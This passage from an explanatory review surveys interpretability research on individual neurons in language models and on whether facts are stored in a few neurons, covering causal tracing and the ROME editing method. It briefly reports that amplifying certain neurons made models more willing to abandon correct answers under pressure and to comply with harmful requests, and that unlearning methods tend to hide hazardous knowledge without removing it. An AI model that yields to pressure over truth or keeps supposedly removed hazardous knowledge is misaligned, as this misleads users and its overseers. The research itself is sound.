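Researchers have found neurons that respond to a single word, a position in the text, a language or a topic, and others that adjust the confidence of the model's predictions. Most of these findings come from 2023 and 2024 studies of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, older model families with ungated neurons. Only a few have been repeated in gated models, and none of the studies behind them examined a mixture-of-experts model.

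### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so it is always clear whether a neuron is active. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the neurons were never active. These dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

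Some of the other neurons in those layers were token detectors. A neuron counted as one if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it was active almost every time one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its 2.4 million neurons. A detector's tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". No single layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers did not.

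The "weather" detector's output vector, when projected onto the vocabulary, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of the detectors had output vectors pointing away from the tokens that activated them. This makes sense because the hidden state starts by representing the current token and must end by predicting the next one. However, Voita and colleagues inferred this suppressive role from the weights and didn't test it by ablation.

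The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. It normalises the hidden state after each sublayer, whereas the other models normalise it before, so a small design choice may change which types of neuron a model develops.

### Position neurons

The same study measured how well a token's position predicts whether a neuron is active. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals along the text, staggered so that together they covered all 2,048 positions. Larger models had no such neurons, only cruder positional ones, such as neurons active only before or after a certain point.

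Position neurons don't fit the key-value account in the previous section, because they don't respond to patterns in the text and their output vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful group of words.

OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, whereas most current models encode position inside attention. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model with no position information, and it still developed position neurons, though not periodic ones. So current models may have position neurons too, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

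### Word combinations in early layers

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied their sparse probes to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. For each of 21 terms, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and the beginning of "International Covenant". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", which did not indicate that it also responded to the other phrases.

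A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase reliably if their other phrases don't overlap. With made-up activations:

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Another phrase that activates A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Another phrase that activates B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Another phrase that activates C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Gurnee and colleagues found a real example of superposition in three neurons in one layer. Each neuron is more active on some other phrase than on "social security", but the sum of their activations is highest for "social security". Word combinations suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the competing phrases never occur at the same time. The first quarter of the layers also had the large input weights and strongly negative biases that the researchers expected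 superposition to produce.

### Languages and other contexts

The 2023 study also found neurons that respond to a property of a whole passage. The researchers averaged each neuron's activations over each passage and trained probes on the averages to predict the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons for French text, Go code and US patents, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that keyword.

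Ablation supported these descriptions. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. A larger model can spread the same work over many more neurons, so a neuron can be specific to French without being important on its own.

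Even these neurons have exceptions. The French neuron was also active on French names in other languages, and many code neurons were inactive in comments. Gurnee and colleagues thought each neuron probably had a single meaning but could not prove it, because rare uses are easy to miss among billions of tokens.

Some context neurons appear as early as the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of them in GPT-2 Small from the model's weights and one short text. The method relies on attention heads that spread their attention widely and pay little regard to content. For such a head, the softmax denominator, the sum that makes the attention weights add up to 1, stays fairly stable from text to text. Once Gibson had measured it on the short text, six of these heads together could be approximated as a weighted sum over the preceding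 tokens:

input to neuron j ≈ Σᵢ (weight of position i) × (contribution of token i to neuron j)

The weights then show how much every token in the vocabulary raises or lowers each neuron's activation, including tokens that the short text doesn't contain. "Favour", "Labour" and "£" raise one neuron's activation, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it, so that neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The approximation assigns about 5 percent of each head's attention to the wrong positions, which should matter little for neurons that add up evidence from many tokens.

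Speech models have comparable neurons for pitch and for classes of sounds, such as vowels. When Lin and colleagues removed about 80 percent of a speech model's feed-forward neurons, the model performed better if they kept these neurons than if they kept the ones with the largest weights.

### Neurons that recur across models

Two models with the same design and training data end up with different weights if training starts from different random values. A neuron that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in sets of five models, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within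 each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference across the four models exceeded 0.5.

By this standard, 4.16 percent of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Small, 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 1.23 percent in GPT-2 Medium. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the researchers could not explain why GPT-2 Small had so many more. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some, usually in the first two layers, responded to a particular word. Others responded to the previous token, a grammatical feature or a topic such as Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron was most active on the letter itself and less active on tokens beginning with it.

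In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 percent a quarter of the way through training to 5.71 percent three quarters of the way through, and over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer.

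Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons, about 94 percent of the total, had little effect. Models trained without any feed-forward sublayers perform clearly worse, so this result needs an independent check.

### Promoting and suppressing groups of words

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by what they add to the residual stream. In their 2024 study, they used vocabulary projection to find one neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, and another that suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Promoting neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the end. This pattern held in all five GPT-2 Medium models and largely held in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

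Suppressing neurons were more active when the next token belonged to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from giving it too high a probability. Geva and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, and these results add a late stage of correction to that account.

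A few neurons affect attention instead. When one neuron in GPT-2 Medium is active, a head in the next layer attends more to the first token of the text. That token usually contributes very little to the head's output, so the neuron effectively reduces that output.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that made the next-token distribution flatter when they fixed its activation at higher values. They called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Its output vector had almost the same effect on every token's score, and raising all scores equally leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But the neuron had large weights, which training penalizes, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

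Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism:

1. The final matrix, which turns the hidden state into logits, nearly ignores certain directions. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about 12 of the 768 dimensions.
2. An entropy neuron's output vector lies almost entirely in those directions. The neuron makes the hidden state longer but barely changes the logits directly.
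3. Before the final matrix reads the hidden state, the model rescales it to a standard size. A longer vector shrinks more, including the parts that the matrix does read.
4. The logits move closer together, which makes the distribution flatter but leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged.

Suppose that the hidden state has three coordinates, that the first two are the logits for "cat" and "dog" after rescaling to length 10, and that the final matrix ignores the third. An entropy neuron now adds (0, 0, 12):

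| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| After rescaling | (8, 6, 0) | (3.08, 2.31, 9.23) |
| Difference between the logits | 2 | 0.77 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.88 | 0.68 |

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activations, once letting the rescaling factor change and once freezing it at its original value. Freezing the factor made no significant difference to the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Because Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B are gated models, entropy neurons are the best-confirmed type in the modern design.

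One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Repeated text activates the neuron strongly. The researchers gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the repetition, capped the neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence. This reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also made the neuron less active, so these heads appear to control it.

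Token-frequency neurons regulate confidence by a more direct route. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend towards the overall frequencies of words. Stolfo and colleagues gave each token t a number based on its frequency p(t) in the training data:

v(t) = log p(t) − average of log p over the vocabulary

Adding a multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens, while subtracting it favours rare ones. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that affect the loss largely through this direction. When one of them became more active, it suppressed common tokens, which moved the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, probably because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. They found the same type of neuron in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, which both have ungated feed-forward layers.

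### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six gated models for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they divided the length of its contribution by the length of the whole sublayer output and averaged this ratio over the answer tokens. The ratio ignores the sign of the activation, so it combines a neuron's two poles. They then selected the most useful neurons by training a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

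The selected neurons made up 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand of each model's total, or only about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The control was a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent for selected and random neurons on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
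| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected activations by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance over truth. However, the trend was uneven, and tripling activations can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter.

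Later tests confirmed the detection result more clearly than the causal one. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on other kinds (chance is 0.5). Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even in sentiment classification or code checking, so they may partly have measured ordinary error. They also didn't repeat the compliance tests.

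*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection again worked, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions for the standard model. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered that model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect. If the selected neurons simply caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. The model may have become more cautious, which would lower accuracy because refusals were counted as wrong, or the intervention may have damaged it in some general way.

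They also tested whether the selected neurons were special. Of the 22 neurons chosen across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that wasn't selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier keeps one and drops the others somewhat arbitrarily. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked near the top. "Hallucination neurons" are therefore better understood as a sample of the many neurons that carry the signal than as a separate type.

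### Depth and current models

| Type | Where researchers found it | Evidence in gated models |
|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons | First half | No direct equivalent, since activations are almost never exactly zero |
| Token detectors | Mostly early layers | Individual examples |
| Position neurons | Mostly early layers in GPT-2, more widely in OPT | No systematic test in these studies |
| Neurons for word combinations | Early layers | No systematic test in these studies |
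| Context and language neurons | Mostly middle layers, some in the first | Individual examples |
| Promoting and suppressing neurons | Second half, with suppression near the end | Individual examples |
| Entropy neurons | Last layers | Found in LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B |
| Token-frequency neurons | Last layer | No systematic test in these studies |

Neurons in early layers generally respond to words and positions, those in middle layers respond to context, and those in late layers affect the prediction. This order partly reflects where researchers looked. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, studied only the last layer because its neurons' output reaches the logits without passing through other layers. There are also exceptions, such as the neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to word fragments like "ab" and "stab".

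Individual examples in gated models include the reinforcement learning neuron described by Choi and colleagues and the neurons that promote "John" and "again". These examples show that similar neurons exist in the newer design, but not that they are as common there as in the older one.

### From clear examples to a share

None of these studies shows what share of neurons has a clear function. Sparse probes pick out only the neurons that best fit a chosen property. Voita and colleagues counted only neurons that met a strict definition. The figure of 1 to 5 percent for universal neurons counts those that recur across models, but a neuron that appears in only one model may be just as easy to interpret. The figures can't be added together, because they come from different models and the types overlap.

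Even a neuron that seems convincing may have the wrong label. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were rare among the non-title examples in the test. To estimate how many neurons have a clear meaning, researchers need to draw neurons at random and judge them all by a standard chosen in advance.

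## Do particular neurons store particular facts?

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must store this fact somewhere in its weights, because the answer isn't in the prompt. The boldest claim is that a handful of neurons store it, so a researcher could find them and rewrite or delete the fact. A more cautious claim is only that the fact is stored somewhere in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. The fact may also be spread across many neurons, each adding something related to it, such as "Irish" or "capital city". The experiments fit this distributed view best, but the claim about a handful of neurons came first and shaped most of the methods.

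### Knowledge neurons in BERT

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron". The researchers built on the interpretation of feed-forward layers as key-value memories and looked for facts among the 36,864 feed-forward neurons of BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The 27,738 facts covered 34 relations, each worded in almost nine ways on average.

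For each prompt, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron at the blank contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They used a baseline of zero, averaged the gradient over 20 points, and kept every neuron that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that did not recur across most wordings of the same fact, since those might respond to the wording rather than the fact.

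This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the procedure largely determined that number. The researchers first required a neuron to recur in 70 percent of the wordings, then raised or lowered this threshold until the average for the relation was between two and five neurons. A looser threshold would have given longer lists, so the count doesn't show how widely BERT spreads a fact.

The interventions are more informative. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Suppressing control neurons, which the researchers selected by activation alone, lowered it by only 1.5 percent, so attribution did find neurons that affect the answer. These changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35. Most of its support therefore came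 from elsewhere in the model.

Some of the neurons were also involved in several facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30 percent of a typical fact's set, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. A neuron that helps the model produce both "Dublin" and "Paris" may contribute the information that the answer is a capital rather than either specific fact.

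Dai and colleagues also checked which texts activated the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on web texts containing both the subject and the answer, but only 0.019 on texts containing the subject alone. But the researchers blanked out the answer, which was always a name or similar term, in the first group and a random word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever a name is missing would show the same difference.

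Their individual examples avoid this problem because all the texts contain both names. The neurons for Dublin had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling it Ireland's capital and largest city, and 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. These neurons seem to respond to the relation between the two names, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how common that is.

### Rewriting the output vectors

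If a neuron stores a fact, changing its output vector should change the fact. To replace an old answer with a new one, Dai and colleagues edited about four neurons per fact, using the embeddings e of the two answers:

w_new = w − e(old) + 8 × e(new)

They tried this on ten facts for each relation. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

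The random neurons are a weak control because many of them were probably almost inactive on the prompt. Changing the output vector of an almost inactive neuron has little effect, whereas a strongly active neuron whose output vector now points towards "Rome" will promote "Rome" even if it had nothing to do with the original answer. A fairer control would have been to edit the most active neurons, which the researchers had already identified for their suppression test.

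They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answers, where a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 100:

| Erased relation | Before | After | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
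| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

BERT predicted birthplaces and occupations poorly even before the edit, so those two rows are weak evidence about erasing knowledge. For citizenship and work location, the edit worsened predictions for the chosen relation more than for others, but much of the model's knowledge of that relation remained. Dai and colleagues called the edits a proof of concept.

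### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the model's internal vectors and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability falls.
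3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the recorded vectors, such as the hidden state at a particular layer and token.

The effect of that vector is the amount of probability it recovers:

effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the effect is 0.4.

In GPT-2 XL, effects were large in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where feed-forward outputs mattered much more than attention outputs. They were also large in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve the fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies it to the position where the model answers.

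Restoring the output of a single sublayer usually had little effect, so about ten neighbouring layers were restored at once to compare attention with feed-forward layers. Causal tracing therefore points to a band of layers and doesn't test individual neurons.

Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in the top layers. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present this as contradicting Meng's result. The choice of token may explain much of the disagreement. Dai's method examined neurons only at the blank, where the model has to produce the answer, while Meng's middle-layer effect appeared at the subject. If the model retrieves a fact at the subject and then moves it to the blank, neurons at the blank will matter mainly in the upper layers. In that case, many of Dai's neurons may help the model express an answer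 it has already retrieved.

### Writing a new fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues used the tracing result to design an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes W, the matrix that narrows one middle feed-forward layer's activations to the width of the residual stream. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as one key-value pair, but in ROME the key k is the whole list of the layer's activations at a token, and the value is the layer's output, Wk.

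To move the Space Needle to Rome, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the layer's activations at the last token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for a layer output v* that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing its general description of the Space Needle.
3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

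The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

C is the average of k kᵀ over ordinary text, so it records how large the activations usually are and which ones occur together. Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v*. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, the formula gives the one with the smallest average squared effect on the layer's outputs for ordinary text. "Rank-one" means the change is a column vector times a row vector.

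The three neurons from the first section show what happens to individual output vectors. Their activations of 1, 0 and 3 produced the output (−3, 2.5). Suppose we want (2, 2.5) instead, a difference of (5, 0), and treat C as the identity matrix to keep the arithmetic simple. The sum of the squared activations is 10, so each output vector changes by its neuron's activation times (0.5, 0):

| Neuron | Activation | Old output vector | Change | New output vector |
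|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The new contributions add up to (2, 2.5), as intended. But the edit also affects other inputs that use the same neurons. For example, the input in the first section with activations of 1, 2 and 0 used to produce (2, 1) and now produces (2.5, 1), because neuron 1 is active for both inputs. With a realistic C, the formula reduces such side effects by moving more of the change to combinations of activations that are rare in ordinary text.

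ROME thus writes one new fact into the output vectors of all the neurons active on the subject, potentially thousands. Even a perfect edit would not support the claim that a few neurons hold the fact. ROME's successor, MEMIT, supports that claim even less, because it spreads each edit over several layers, which lets it insert thousands of facts at once.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

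In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship between a layer's causal tracing effect for a fact and the success of editing the fact in that layer. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing shows where a fact is, and editing rewrites it there, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Instead, the choice of layer alone predicted success far better than the tracing effect did, and adding the tracing effect barely improved the prediction.

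They then varied the task, for example by erasing a fact or making the model recall it despite noise in the subject. Only the noise version, which closely resembles causal tracing, was noticeably related to the tracing effects, and even there the choice of layer mattered more.

An edit can succeed in the wrong place because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose that one layer raises the score for "Seattle" by 3. An edit to a different layer that raises "Rome" by 5 changes the model's answer, but it overrides the original contribution without removing it. Dai's edits are open to the same objection. "Unlearning" methods can have a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

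A defender of causal tracing can reply that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing identifies vectors that carry enough information to restore an answer, but the place where information can be read is not necessarily a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues accept this and do not dismiss tracing as meaningless. If the defender is right, however, ROME's success no longer confirms that the fact was in the layer it edited.

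### Grammar neurons and edits that don't carry over

Niu and colleagues extended the criticism by applying Dai's procedure to grammar. They used 1,000 sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The procedure located grammatical number as neatly as it had located facts. In BERT, one neuron in layer 10 received high attribution scores for both "this" and "that", and another in layer 9 did for both "these" and "those".

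Suppressing such neurons changed the probabilities BERT gave to the words but had a limited effect on which word it ranked higher. The neurons also seemed to respond to superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which contexts, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

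The discovery of grammar neurons shows that Dai and colleagues' method isn't specific to facts. They had already written that it would apply to other types of knowledge. The result doesn't rule out fact neurons, since a network could contain both. But the method finds neurons that consistently raise the probability of a word, so calling one of them a knowledge neuron requires further evidence about what it responds to.

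Niu and colleagues also examined whether edits carry over to related statements. Earlier evaluations had mostly used simple rewordings, such as "Canada's capital is" instead of "The capital of Canada is". On that kind of test, editing methods succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues (2023) had asked for more. After an edit that moved the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also name Boston, not Dublin, as the city of study. Success on such questions was only about 50 percent. Niu and colleagues added two requirements, and ROME failed both:

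- **Symmetry:** if an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome.
- **Synonyms:** an edit about who treats a toothache should also apply to tooth pain.

The symmetry test may be too strict. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME changes an association in only one direction. A one-way edit may therefore resemble what ordinary training produces.

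This defence does not cover the Harvard example. An unedited model can often combine two facts it has learned, so an edit that changes the university but not the city has changed one association without updating others that depend on it. One would expect this if different parts of the model contribute to answering different questions about the same subject.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Dai and colleagues follow a definition by which a model knows a fact if it can fill in the blank correctly. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to also get it right when the relation is reversed or the wording changes. BERT can meet the first standard and fail the second, and neither definition determines how many neurons are involved. The language of storage is still common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues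 (2026), describes the feed-forward layer as detecting "Knowledge Keys" and writing the retrieved knowledge back to the residual stream.

### How the model divides up the work of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what each part of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J contributes to recalling a fact, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They mainly used attention knockout, in which they prevented one position from attending to another over a range of layers, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

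"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) describes three steps in how a model recalls a fact. Early feed-forward layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token, whatever the prompt asks about. Information about the relation then reaches the prompt's last token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's position.

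Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by translating the subject's hidden state into vocabulary tokens and counting how many of the top 50 were plausible attributes of the subject. This count rose through the layers. Disabling early feed-forward layers greatly reduced it, while disabling attention had a smaller effect. This is better evidence that feed-forward layers contribute to recall than a successful edit is, because it measures what the layers add in the unedited model and what is lost without them.

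Geva and colleagues also found that many of the attention heads involved in extraction had associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so some of the fact may lie outside the feed-forward layers. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) similarly found that some components responded mainly to the subject and others mainly to the relation. None was sufficient alone, but their contributions added up to the correct answer.

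### Looking inside the lookup

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) then tried to explain the enrichment step neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They studied how a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model performs a narrow task, recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. The first layers combined the tokens of the athlete's name, several feed-forward layers looked up the sport, and attention moved the result to the end of the prompt.

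The researchers could identify the stages but could not fully explain the lookup itself. They tested a simple hypothesis, that each important neuron recognises particular combinations of name tokens and directly adds the corresponding sport. If so, the feed-forward layers involved shouldn't need one another's outputs. The researchers replaced what each layer passed to a later one with its average value. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2, so the layers were probably building on intermediate results. The researchers could not break these intermediate results down into neurons with individual meanings.

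They suggest that this may be unavoidable. If nothing about a name indicates the athlete's sport, a lookup is pure memorisation, and there may be no meaningful concept between the name and the answer. Many other facts are less arbitrary. A surname can suggest a nationality, for instance, so a model can combine memorised cases with rules of thumb. Neurons may be easier to interpret for such facts than for athletes' sports.

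Other researchers looked for neurons that serve a subject or a relation instead of a complete fact. A search over 200 popular entities in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, found neurons in early layers that were consistently active at the end of an entity's name, a location that fits the enrichment step. A study of 12 relations in two Llama-2 models found neurons associated with each relation, and switching off more of a relation's neurons made the models fail on more of its facts. Both kinds of neuron are more general than a knowledge neuron. A neuron that responds to "Ireland" could help the model recall the country's capital, language and currency, and a neuron that responds to questions about capitals could help it recall the capital of any country.

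### Many neurons, related concepts

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap revisited fact recall by studying what the relevant neurons add to the residual stream. They switched off the neurons that supported an answer and used the J-lens to interpret those neurons' output vectors. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

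According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), removing a fact meant removing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The probability of the answer's first token fell gradually as the researchers removed more neurons. If a few neurons had held the fact, the probability should have collapsed once those were gone.

These numbers are compatible with Dai's results. Removing about four neurons in BERT weakened the correct answer, while eliminating it in Shone and Dunlap's tests took dozens or hundreds. Even those larger counts can be a small share of a model's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so 44 is about one in 10,000, roughly the same share as four in BERT, and 273 is about six in 10,000. The counts are upper limits, because a better way of ranking the neurons might find a smaller set that works.

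When the researchers removed neurons that helped a model recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Jorge Luis Borges, according to 新智元. Made-up numbers show how this could happen:

| Group of neurons | Added to "García Márquez" | Added to "Borges" |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American writer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Colombia | 1.5 | 0 |
| Novelist | 1.0 | 0.2 |
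| Total | 4.5 | 2.4 |

García Márquez still leads by 3.0 to 2.4 if the "Colombia" group is removed, and by 3.5 to 2.2 if the "novelist" group is removed. Removing both puts Borges ahead by 2.2 to 2.0. No single group contains the fact that García Márquez wrote the book, but together they produce the right answer. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some hallucinations may arise this way, when a model lacks one piece of information and gives an answer that fits the rest.

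The findings of Shone and Dunlap and of Nanda and colleagues seem to conflict because the two groups set different standards. Nanda's group wanted to explain how neurons turn a particular name into the right sport, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add once they are active. A neuron can add a clear concept, such as "Colombia", even if nobody can explain why it is active on this book title and not on another. Explaining why it is active matters for storage, because the link between the title and Colombia is part of the fact.

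Calling a neuron "related" to a fact is also a weaker claim than saying it stores the fact. Many concepts are connected to a famous novel, so the finding would be stronger if a control measured how often equally active but unimportant neurons also seem related. Eighteen facts are too few to show how the number of neurons varies with a fact's familiarity, or between arbitrary facts and those that follow a pattern.

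### One fact on its way through the model

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the experiments suggest the following sequence. No one has traced this sentence through every step in a single model, so the table combines evidence from several models and facts:

| Step | What probably happens | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early layers combine the tokens of "Space Needle" at its last token | Well supported for names of several tokens |
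| 2 | Early and middle feed-forward layers add attributes such as "Seattle" and "tower" there | Well supported for groups of layers in older models, but not explained neuron by neuron |
| 3 | Attention carries "is in the city of" to the last token of the prompt | Supported by attention knockout |
| 4 | Attention heads in later layers extract "Seattle" from the subject's position | Well supported, though some heads also hold associations of their own |
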